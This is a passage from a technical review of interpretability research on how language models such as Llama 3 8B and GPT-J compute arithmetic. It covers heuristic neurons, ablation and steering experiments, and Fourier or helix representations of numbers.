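Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried the same approach on addition in Llama 3 8B. They selected the 320 neurons with the largest average effect across layers 16 to 31, and matched only 66 of them, about 20%, to a number pattern. They concluded that looking at the strongest activations misses the other 80%.

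The gap between 20% and 91% looks like a failed replication, but the two figures don't measure the same thing:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3,200 per operator, 200 from each layer | 320 for addition, from all the layers together |
| Patterns | Five types, for operands and results | One digit of the result: units, tens or hundreds |
| Ranking of problems | Activation, times the answer's score for direct patterns | Absolute size of the activation |
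| Operands | 0 to 300 | 0 to 999 |

Du and colleagues used only 30 patterns, none of which covers a range like 150 to 180 or any property of the operands. No pattern would have fit a neuron such as 10226, which responds to small operands.

The narrower list may not explain the whole gap. Naganna and colleagues applied the original classifier to neurons that matter for sums in digits, in words and in code. On the digit prompts, the most common family was digit patterns in the result, with 808 neurons, compared with 596 for remainders of the result and 387 for its ranges. The comparison is rough because the digit-pattern family also includes patterns with two fixed digits, such as ".64". Still, it suggests that the different ranking of problems may have made Du and colleagues miss some matches.

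Du and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons together, and it identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. So the neurons carry this information as a group, although most don't match a single digit on their own. The classifier succeeds partly because it can use weak activations as well as strong ones, and can combine neurons that each separate the digits only partially.

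### Tests with other methods

Arora and colleagues looked for digit neurons in a different way, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the output on each sum, then scored the neuron by how often its contribution is larger on a random sum with a given property than on a random sum without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, while a score near 1 or 0 means that the contribution reliably indicates whether a sum has the property. The score uses every sum, not just those with the strongest activations, and its chance level is the same for common and rare properties.

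For each of the ten possible last digits, they found at least one neuron with a score of 0.9 or more, whose contributions formed clean parallel diagonals. They ran the same search for remainders after division by 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, the divisors that share no factor with 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. These low scores show that the search doesn't find a strong match for just any pattern, and the 91% lacks this kind of control. The low scores also cast doubt on labels like "the sum leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3", at least for sums below 200. The test did not cover multiplication, so it doesn't count against the neuron for multiples of 13.

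Arora and colleagues also found many neurons for the tens digit, but these neurons' grids were noisier. The researchers suspect that some of these neurons approximate the size of the sum instead of computing the digit, in which case a range would be a better label.

Baeumel and colleagues instead suggest that neurons labelled as range or modulo detectors may each do part of a digit-by-digit calculation. They drew smaller grids, with the ten possible digits on each axis, and averaged a neuron's activation over all problems with the same pair of digits in a given place. Neuron 2705 in layer 23 responds to results from 900 to 999, which are those with a 9 in the hundreds place. Neuron 136 in layer 19 responds to even results, which can be identified from the units digit alone. As expected, the first neuron belongs to the hundreds group and the second to the units group.

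This fits some labels well, but the study was small and covered only the neurons that best separate digits, so it was likely to find digit patterns. Neuron 12439 fits less easily because its range, from 150 to 180, depends on the hundreds and tens digits together and includes several values of the tens digit.

### Precision, recall and the neurons without a label

We usually judge a detector by its precision and recall. Say a neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds some cutoff. Its precision is the share of problems it fires on that fit the pattern. Its recall is the share of all fitting problems that it fires on. If neuron 12439 fired on 3,000 subtractions, and 2,700 of them had a result from 150 to 180, its precision would be 90%. Its recall would be 2,700 out of the 4,216 subtractions with results in that range, or 64%.

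The labelling algorithm can't distinguish a neuron that misses problems fitting its pattern from one that activates for problems that don't fit. It compares the problems that fit the pattern with an equal number of problems that activate the neuron most, so each fitting problem missing from the neuron's list is replaced by one that doesn't fit. Precision and recall are therefore equal. A neuron that barely earned the label "150 to 180" would miss 1,686 fitting problems and include 1,686 others. The score would not show whether a higher activation cutoff would make the neuron precise but incomplete. Such a neuron could still be useful if other neurons cover the problems it misses. Nikankin and colleagues report that some heuristic neurons have low recall. For example, a neuron might activate for most problems whose first number is even, but not when that number is 226.

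Because the algorithm looks only at the top $k$ problems, it also can't distinguish a detector from a gauge. Suppose a neuron's activation simply rises with the first number, from 0 to 300. Its top problems are those with the largest first numbers, so it matches "the first number is from 200 to 300" perfectly. But it also separates 50 from 100, and later layers could use that difference. Du and colleagues' measure of how "clean" a neuron is avoids this problem, since it compares whole distributions of activations:

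$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\mu_{\text{fit}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{other}}^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the neuron's activation, computed separately for sums that fit the pattern and sums that don't. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 clearly separates results ending in 7 from the rest, while the activation distributions of neuron 10024 in layer 18 overlap for different last digits.

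Arora and colleagues also found neuron 10436, which supports sums ending in 7 when its activation is negative (score 0.99) and tends to support sums ending in 6 when its activation is positive (score 0.81), so a single label for its strongest activations would describe only one of the two patterns.

Precision also depends on the kind of text. An automatic description of neuron 10436, produced from ordinary text, mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in passages about US presidents. The description of a neuron for sums with a 6 in the tens place mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. Both neurons may well be precise among sums, but they are not dedicated to arithmetic. Labels can shift even within arithmetic. Only 31% of the neurons that Naganna and colleagues compared kept exactly the same families of labels across digits, words and code.

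About 290 neurons per operator, or 9%, have no label. Nikankin and colleagues inspected some of them by hand and found no clear pattern in their grids. The value vectors also give few clues. An addition neuron in layer 22 promotes 844, 839, 568, 216 and 636, which seem unrelated. A subtraction neuron in layer 19 promotes 344, 3, 444, 509 and 4, four of which contain only the digits 3 and 4.

These neurons ranked among the top 200 in their layers, so patching them affects the answer. Nikankin and colleagues say they may also implement heuristics that nobody has recognised yet. That is possible, but the explanation becomes hard to refute if it counts unlabelled neurons as undiscovered heuristics. The neurons might instead carry several weak patterns at once, or belong to a representation that can only be understood by looking at many neurons together.

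## Whether the pattern detectors together produce the answer

A label such as "results from 150 to 180" describes one neuron. With their "bag of heuristics", Nikankin and colleagues make a much larger claim, that thousands of such neurons together are the mechanism that produces "158". Their argument has four premises:

1. The neurons that matter for a sum detect simple number patterns.
2. A neuron that detects its pattern raises the logits of answers that fit it, either directly or through later neurons.
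3. These small increases add up to more for the right answer than for any other number.
4. No other process does the main work.

The labels and value vectors give some evidence that neurons detect patterns and promote answers that fit them. Further experiments are needed to test whether their combined effect produces the answer. The hardest claim to establish is that nothing else is mainly responsible for the answer, because that claim also concerns the rest of the network.

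### How three weak rules can pick out 158

In an invented example, one group of neurons adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds 3 to the logit of every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1.5 to the logit of every number from 130 to 160. All other contributions are zero.

| Answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 130 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
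| 168 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 178 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 148 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 155 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 258 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The range from 150 to 180 and the last digit of 8 leave 158, 168 and 178 tied at 5. The overlapping range breaks the tie, so no single neuron has to contain the answer.

Although 158 ranks first, its probability is only 15% when the output is limited to the numbers from 0 to 999. The 95 numbers that end in 8 but lie outside both ranges have a combined probability of 43%. Doubling every contribution, for instance by having twice as many neurons of each kind, raises the probability of 158 to 80%. So three patterns are enough to rank the answer first, but a model may need many neurons per pattern to give it a high probability.

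### Removing one pattern at a time

In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed every neuron labeled with a given pattern, such as "the first number is even". They then measured the model's accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that don't, all of which the model normally gets right.

On the fitting prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. (It is odd that the starting figure is below 100%, given how the prompts were chosen.) For most patterns, accuracy fell less on the prompts that don't fit. This comparison is a good control because the same neurons are missing in both cases, so general damage to the network should reduce accuracy about equally on both sets.

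However, this result follows partly from how the neurons were labeled. A neuron gets a direct label because it contributes most to the right answer on prompts that fit the label. Removing it should therefore do the most harm on those prompts, even if the label misdescribes what the neuron detects. The experiment could still have failed, for example if the contributions had been too small to matter, so it is better evidence that the contributions matter than that the labels are right.

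After the ablation, the model still answered about two thirds of the prompts that fit the pattern correctly. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to the low recall of some neurons and to each prompt depending on several unrelated patterns, so that the others can still produce the answer. Both explanations are plausible, but a separate mechanism elsewhere in the network would also preserve accuracy.

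### Removing the neurons that one sum should need

Their other knockout experiment starts from a single prompt. For 226 - 68, the patterns that apply include an even first number, a result from 150 to 180 and a result that ends in 8. The researchers zeroed the neurons that best match the applicable patterns and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons whose patterns don't apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they zeroed the matching neurons. The difference was clearest in the two Llama models.

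I would be wrong to dismiss this as circular.

The researchers chose the neurons by label, without measuring their effects on that prompt, so the labels help predict which neurons a sum depends on.

But the choice of neurons also uses the right answer. Neurons that promote numbers from 150 to 180, or numbers ending in 8, all make 158 more likely. If they are the last step, removing them makes 158 less likely however the model computes the answer. A neuron in layer 24 that activates on results from 150 to 180 needs information about the size of 226 - 68. Earlier layers may already have worked out the difference, in which case the neuron only helps turn it into an output token. Or the neuron may combine rough information about the two numbers itself, in which case it does part of the subtraction. The knockout doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it would have the same result in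 both.

### What the wrong answers show

An explanation of how a model gets arithmetic right should also help explain its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether Llama 3 8B makes mistakes because too few neurons have patterns that match the prompt, or because those neurons promote the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 prompts that the model gets right with 50 that it gets wrong.

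The wrongly answered prompts had more associated neurons on average than the correctly answered ones, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher on the correctly answered prompts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because these neurons promote the right answer too weakly, but a slight difference between two averages is weak evidence for that.

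The model picks the number with the highest logit, so whether it answers correctly also depends on the totals for other numbers. In the invented example, another group of neurons might add 2 to the logit of every number from 160 to 190. Then 168 and 178 would reach 7 and beat 158, although the total for 158 would still be 6.5. A better test would compare the neurons' contributions to the right answer with their contributions to the wrong answer the model gave.

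Other studies suggest that a model's activations contain more information about its mistakes. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses one probe to read the answer the model is about to give and another to read the correct answer. Disagreement between the two is an effective sign of an error, so the correct answer is often still readable when the model gets the sum wrong. The bag of heuristics is consistent with this, but it doesn't predict which sums will go wrong.

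*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for sums of several numbers. It describes the carry as a continuous signal that the model has to round to a whole number. Internal noise can push the signal across a rounding threshold and make a digit wrong, so errors should be most common when the signal is close to a threshold. We can't compare the two accounts on the same mistakes until the bag of heuristics yields an equally specific prediction.

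Naganna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's arithmetic errors probably don't come from missing neurons. They took problems that the model solves in one format, such as code, but gets wrong in digits. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This fits the finding that wrongly answered prompts have plenty of associated neurons. However, the successful run had already computed the right answer, so the copied activations may just transfer it.

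### Heuristics during training

A model might first learn sums in some other way and develop heuristics later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for an earlier mechanism in 13 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, from training step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000.

The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually during training. At each stage, the heuristic neurons that would still have the same role at the end accounted for, on average, 79% of the total contribution of all heuristic neurons present, so the heuristics that later disappeared were less important.

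The knockout was also repeated for individual prompts at each stage, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operator. Zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer, about 450 in total, reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. Removing random heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

Nikankin and colleagues say on their project page that this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". That seems too strong, because an algorithm that produces its result through these neurons would also fail when they are knocked out. The study also starts at step 23,000, because that is the earliest version of the model with good arithmetic, so it can't show how the ability first formed. Even the final model gets most additions and subtractions wrong. The experiment does make it unlikely that an entirely separate set of neurons produced the correct answers during the last five sixths of training.

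### Changing a digit on purpose

Du and colleagues broke Llama 3 8B's answers to addition problems and also changed them into particular wrong answers, which is harder. When they set 320 selected neurons to zero, about 0.14% of those in the second half of the network, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they set 320 random neurons to zero instead, accuracy averaged 92.1% over three random sets.

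For the finer test, they used their linear classifier for the digits of the result. Its weights show how strongly each neuron's activation counts for or against each digit. Changing the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137 then takes two steps:

1. Set the 50 neurons with the largest weights for a final 6, positive or negative, to zero.
2. Set the 50 neurons with the largest weights for a final 7 to their average activations over sums that end in 7.

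Across all 90 pairs of different digits, this changed the ones digit to the chosen digit in 81.4% of cases and the tens digit in 68.1%. Du and colleagues describe success in terms of the chosen digit, so some successful changes may have altered other digits too.

The method works less well elsewhere:

| Model | Operation | Digit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | Ones | 81.4% |
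| Llama 3 8B | Addition | Tens | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | Hundreds | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | Ones | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Addition | Ones | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | Ones | 42.3% |

The success rate was low for the hundreds digit, even though the researchers changed 100 neurons per digit instead of 50. The method almost always failed when the original sum was below 200. Subtraction took 150 neurons per digit.

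Du and colleagues noticed that the ones digit is harder to change to a more distant digit. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. The next table averages their published success rates by the distance between the old and new digits, counted around a circle where 9 is next to 0.

| Distance | Ones digit | Tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 71% |
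| 2 | 93% | 82% |
| 3 | 78% | 54% |
| 4 | 68% | 72% |
| 5 | 62% | 54% |

Changing the ones digit of the answer succeeds steadily less often as the new digit gets further from the original, measured around a circle on which 9 and 0 are neighbors. Changing a final 9 to a 0 worked in 99.4% of cases. Du and colleagues suggest that the model's helical representation of numbers may be responsible for this pattern. One possible reason is that the method changes at most 100 of the 320 neurons, while the others still respond to the original sum. If the effects of these unchanged neurons vary smoothly around the circle, those that promote a final 6 will also somewhat promote a 7, but will work against a 1.

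The pattern was different for the tens digit, where changes from odd to odd or even to even succeeded in 77% of cases, compared with 61% for changes between odd and even. Some of the unchanged neurons may respond to whether the tens digit is odd or even, but the experiment didn't test this.

Du and colleagues also used the method to repair mistakes. The model got the ones digit wrong on 388 sums, and changing the top 50 neurons corrected 213 of them. The researchers had to supply the correct digit, so this doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself.

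Steering neurons towards a chosen digit gives stronger evidence than knocking them out, because general damage would rarely produce that digit. It shows that a small group of neurons can control part of the answer. It is weaker evidence on whether each neuron is a simple detector, since only 66 of the 320 matched one of Du and colleagues' digit patterns. It also doesn't show how the neurons get their activations in an ordinary sum, because the researchers set those activations themselves.

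### What zeroing can exaggerate or hide

All of these knockouts set activations to zero, which can make a neuron look more important than it is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and they showed no sign of carrying information about the particular capital.

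This is less of a worry for the arithmetic neurons, because the researchers selected them by patching in values from other prompts, a test that would not have detected a constant signal. Still, part of the fall from 92.0% to 0.3% could come from removing a constant component. Repeating the knockout with activations from other sums would show how much.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Yavuz also studied questions that take two steps, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". Patching a group of 12 neurons often made three small models give the intermediate answer instead. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. If arithmetic neurons are similarly redundant, removing one pattern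 will understate its role, and the 50 neurons that steer a digit may not be the only 50 that can.

Other neurons can also appear to compensate for a loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged statements true or false. They varied the signal from one or two important neurons and measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the right answer. Within the normal range of activations, that contribution roughly followed a straight line:

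$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run and 0 when the signal is gone. Suppose a later neuron has an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of -3. It normally contributes -2, which counts against the right answer. When the signal disappears, it contributes 1, which looks like a repair of 3 units, although no backup has switched on. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a reliably negative $\gamma$. If later components offset the signal in a similar way when the model does sums, the average loss of 29 points understates how much the removed neurons normally contribute.

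### Whether the bag is unordered

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as an "unordered combination" of heuristic types. In one sense this is trivially true, because the final logit is a sum of contributions and the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. The same would be true of a transformer that carried out column addition.

None of the experiments changes the connections between heuristic neurons, so they don't show that the neurons work without needing each other's results, which would be a more interesting claim. The indirect heuristics count against that claim, because they supposedly supply features to later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that when GPT-J does addition, MLP layers 14 to 18 first build a representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 then mostly turn it into logits.

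Baeumel and colleagues tested a different structure, in which separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. They replaced one group's activations with those from another sum. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

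Copying the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, a sum with a carry, shifted the answer to 347 + 231 from 578 mainly towards 572, not 582. The units group therefore seems to change the units digit without passing on the carry, which the model probably handles elsewhere.

If heuristic neurons belong to these digit groups, the bag of heuristics is organised by digit, but that doesn't show that the model computes the answer in ordered steps. The evidence that the groups are separate is also limited, because many swaps failed and the groups are large, covering about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average.

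### What would count against the bag

The claim that a model uses a bag of heuristics can be hard to refute. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post that defends heuristics as a general account of neural networks, concedes that a large enough bag can reproduce basically anything.

One remedy is to specify the rules before looking inside the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparisons of quantities. It derives candidate heuristics and the correct rule from the task, then checks which best predicts the model's answers and its responses to interventions.

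A direct test for arithmetic would be to replace each neuron's activation with the value its label implies, which none of the experiments above does. A neuron labelled "150 to 180" would get one fixed activation for every result in that range and another for every result outside it. If the model still answered correctly, the labelled patterns would be enough to produce the answer, but if accuracy collapsed, the model would depend on details missing from the labels.

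### What the result implies for better mathematics

Nikankin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that better mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architectures, rather than adjustments to a finished model. But their results show that one-step arithmetic can improve a great deal without an obvious change in mechanism. They found heuristic neurons in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, although the 70B model is much better at multiplication and worse at division.

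Language models have since become much better at mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991. This shows that language models can do advanced mathematics, but not that they answer "226 - 68 =" by a different mechanism. A model that writes out many steps can check its results and correct mistakes, which a model that must answer in a single step can't do. The same heuristics could still produce the short sums within those steps.

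## Periodic representations of numbers and the neurons that add them

Du and colleagues changed the last digit of Llama 3 8B's answers most reliably when the new digit was close to the old one on a circle of the ten digits. We would expect this if the model represents numbers as angles. Several groups have found such representations in language models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that three models add numbers by adding their angles. They present this as a general algorithm, so it seems to be an alternative to the bag of heuristics.

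### A number as a set of angles

On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so we can add the angles for 10 and 3 to find where the hand points. We can add last digits the same way on a clock with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ has the angle $360° \times n/T$. A network can represent this angle with two directions in the residual stream, one for its cosine and one for its sine. This pair is called a Fourier feature. The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles.

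One circle gives only a remainder, so a model needs several. For 18 + 4, four circles give these angles:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Sum | Sum without full turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432° | 72° |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396° | 36° |

The last column contains the angles of 22, but 2, 42, 62 and 82 have the same angles on all four circles. Distinguishing them requires longer periods.

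A model can turn angles into logits by scoring each candidate answer with the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the angle of the sum. The cosine is 1 if the two angles are equal and -1 if they are opposite. The next table shows the total of these cosines across periods, with every period weighted equally.

| Candidate | Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 | With periods 50 and 100 added |
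|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 23 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 42 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 122 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Periods 50 and 100 separate 22 from 42, but not from 122, which is 100 away. A model whose only periods were these six would also need some other sign of a number's size.

The short periods make neighboring numbers easier to tell apart. A single circle of period 100 gives every number below 100 its own angle, but the cosine of the angle between 22 and 23 is only 0.002 less than the cosine of 1 that identical numbers give, so a little noise would hide the difference. On the circle of period 2, the cosine of the angle between 22 and 23 is −1, which is lower by 2.

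Reading out the answer is easy for a network, since the cosine of the difference is just a dot product with a fixed vector for each candidate. Adding the angles is harder. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Each term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Adding vectors and multiplying them by fixed matrices can't produce such products, so an attention or MLP layer has to compute them.

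### Small models trained on clock arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues first found the Clock algorithm in a single-layer transformer trained only to add numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised those pairs, and it solved the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

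The trained model used five frequencies. The best-fitting sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum slightly improved the model's predictions. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies did not hurt it. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for a full-sized language model, because the researchers could follow the computation through all the weights.

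Even on this task, however, a network can represent numbers on circles without using the Clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar network whose attention was fixed, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. The network still placed numbers on circles, but it averaged the two vectors instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line identifies the sum. The researchers called this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the circle into slices.

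The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a circle of period 10, 1 is opposite 6 and 2 is opposite 7, so both midpoints are at the centre and the network can't distinguish 1 + 6 from 2 + 7. The logit of a candidate $c$ on one circle therefore has an extra factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

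where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for a clock with $p$ positions and a whole number $k$. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in their network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. Several circles together made up for the weak spots. One circle solved 32.8% of the sums, and three solved 91.4%.

Researchers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both kinds of network approximate the same map, from pairs of angles to their sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings leads to different circuits, and that one-layer MLPs use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers.

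### Waves in a fine-tuned GPT-2

Ordinary sums don't wrap around like hours, so it is less obvious that circles should help. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

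They treated the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520 as a signal and split it into waves. Strong peaks appeared at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The long waves raised the logits of numbers near the answer, and the short ones raised the logits of numbers with the right remainder. To test both roles, the researchers filtered waves out of the outputs of the MLP and attention layers. They classed waves with periods of up to about 10 as high-frequency. The table shows the accuracy after filtering.

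| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| High-frequency | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLP layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but usually kept the right last digit. Its errors were smaller than 6 when the short waves in the attention layers were removed instead. So in this model the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers contribute much to the last digit. The same division probably doesn't hold in Llama 3 8B, where Yan switched off all attention from layer 18 onwards with almost no loss.

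Zhou and colleagues suspect that closed models use Fourier features too, because all the errors they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10. This is weak evidence, because a model that combined a last-digit rule with a poor estimate of the sum would make the same errors, and so would one that did column addition and sometimes failed to carry.

### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked with models that had no special training on sums. They focused on GPT-J, whose plain MLP layers are easier to analyse, and on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the vector at a number's position has a component that grows in a straight line with the number, and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

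$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

where $C$ is a matrix of fitted weights. A line combined with one circle gives a spiral like a corkscrew, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in the fitted helix for the original first number. They measured how much the logit of the original answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they patched in the whole original vector, its projection onto the nine directions in which the vectors vary most (the principal components), and a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table gives the rise in the best layer.

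| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the whole vector, compared with 73% for the principal components. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and failed when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting. These are good controls, since a fit with nine terms could otherwise succeed through flexibility alone. For division, multiplication and the equation, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it misses something that these tasks require.

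At the "=" position, a helix for the *sum* fits GPT-J's vectors well. In some layers its nine terms restore the answer better than 27 principal components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark then sorted the parts of the model by what they contribute:

- Eleven attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the last position.
- MLP layers 14 to 18 mainly take in those two helices, and their outputs look more and more like the helix of the sum. Most of their effect on the answer passes through later layers.
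- MLP layers 19 to 27 mainly take in the helix of the sum and raise the logit of the answer directly.

Nine other heads matter. Five late ones pass the sum's helix to the output, and four carry a mixture of all three helices.

They also tested this account on single neurons. For each of the 4,587 most important neurons, they fitted a sum of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, using the same four periods, to the input of its activation function. They then replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones and mean-ablated all other neurons. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The bag-of-heuristics account has not yet had a comparable test.

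This impressive result shows that waves describe what the neurons respond to, but not that the model gets from the two separate helices to the sum by adding angles. Each fit has 27 adjustable numbers and includes waves in $a+b$, which the researchers calculated from the true sum, so the fits for late neurons already contain the right answer.

For the same reason, the helix of the sum at the last position is weaker evidence for the Clock than Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest. If a model represents all numbers as helices, it will probably represent its answer as a helix too, however it computed that answer. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the model combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities, but could not isolate that computation.

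They suggest that a model might use circles because tiny errors on a line can turn 57 into 58, whereas circles with short periods keep neighbouring numbers far apart. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding numbers along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

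### How neurons can multiply

The missing step needs products like $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$. A plain neuron can provide them if it receives both waves added together and its activation function is curved. For example, if the function behaved like a square, the activation would be

$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta)^2 = \cos^2\alpha + \cos^2\beta + 2\cos\alpha\cos\beta$$

The last term is the product we want, and other neurons with shifted waves can cancel the first two. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) reports neurons of this kind in a small two-layer transformer that adds on a clock with 59 positions. The inputs to their activation functions match a sum of two cosines almost perfectly, and the part of the network that contains them gets 99.94% of the sums right on its own.

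Gated neurons, like those in Llama, can multiply waves more easily because their activation is already a product of two readings. If the gate weights respond to one number and the linear input weights (or "up" weights) to the other, the neuron multiplies a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$. The Swish function removes most of the product when the gate reading is negative, but adding a second neuron with both input vectors negated gives the exact product, since $\text{Swish}(z) - \text{Swish}(-z) = z$. Eight gated neurons can therefore compute all four products in the identities for one period.

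One product isn't enough, though:

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(\alpha+\beta) + \cos(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

Half of it depends on the difference between the numbers. On an activation grid, such a neuron would show a regular pattern of dots rather than the diagonals of a neuron that responds only to the sum. The diagonals appear only when the difference terms of several neurons cancel out.

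### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that seem to work this way. They started with questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Earlier work had shown that language models represent months on a circle of twelve, so the obvious guess was that Llama answers by moving six steps around that circle.

To find the month six months after August, Llama seems to add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into a month. Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, so that swapping only those directions between two prompts also swaps the answer. When they copied these directions from an ordinary sum like 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama answered "February", the month that 14 stands for if we keep counting after December. When they copied them from "six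 months after August" into an ordinary sum, Llama answered 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases. In 63% of the months questions that Llama got wrong, the intermediate sum was still right.

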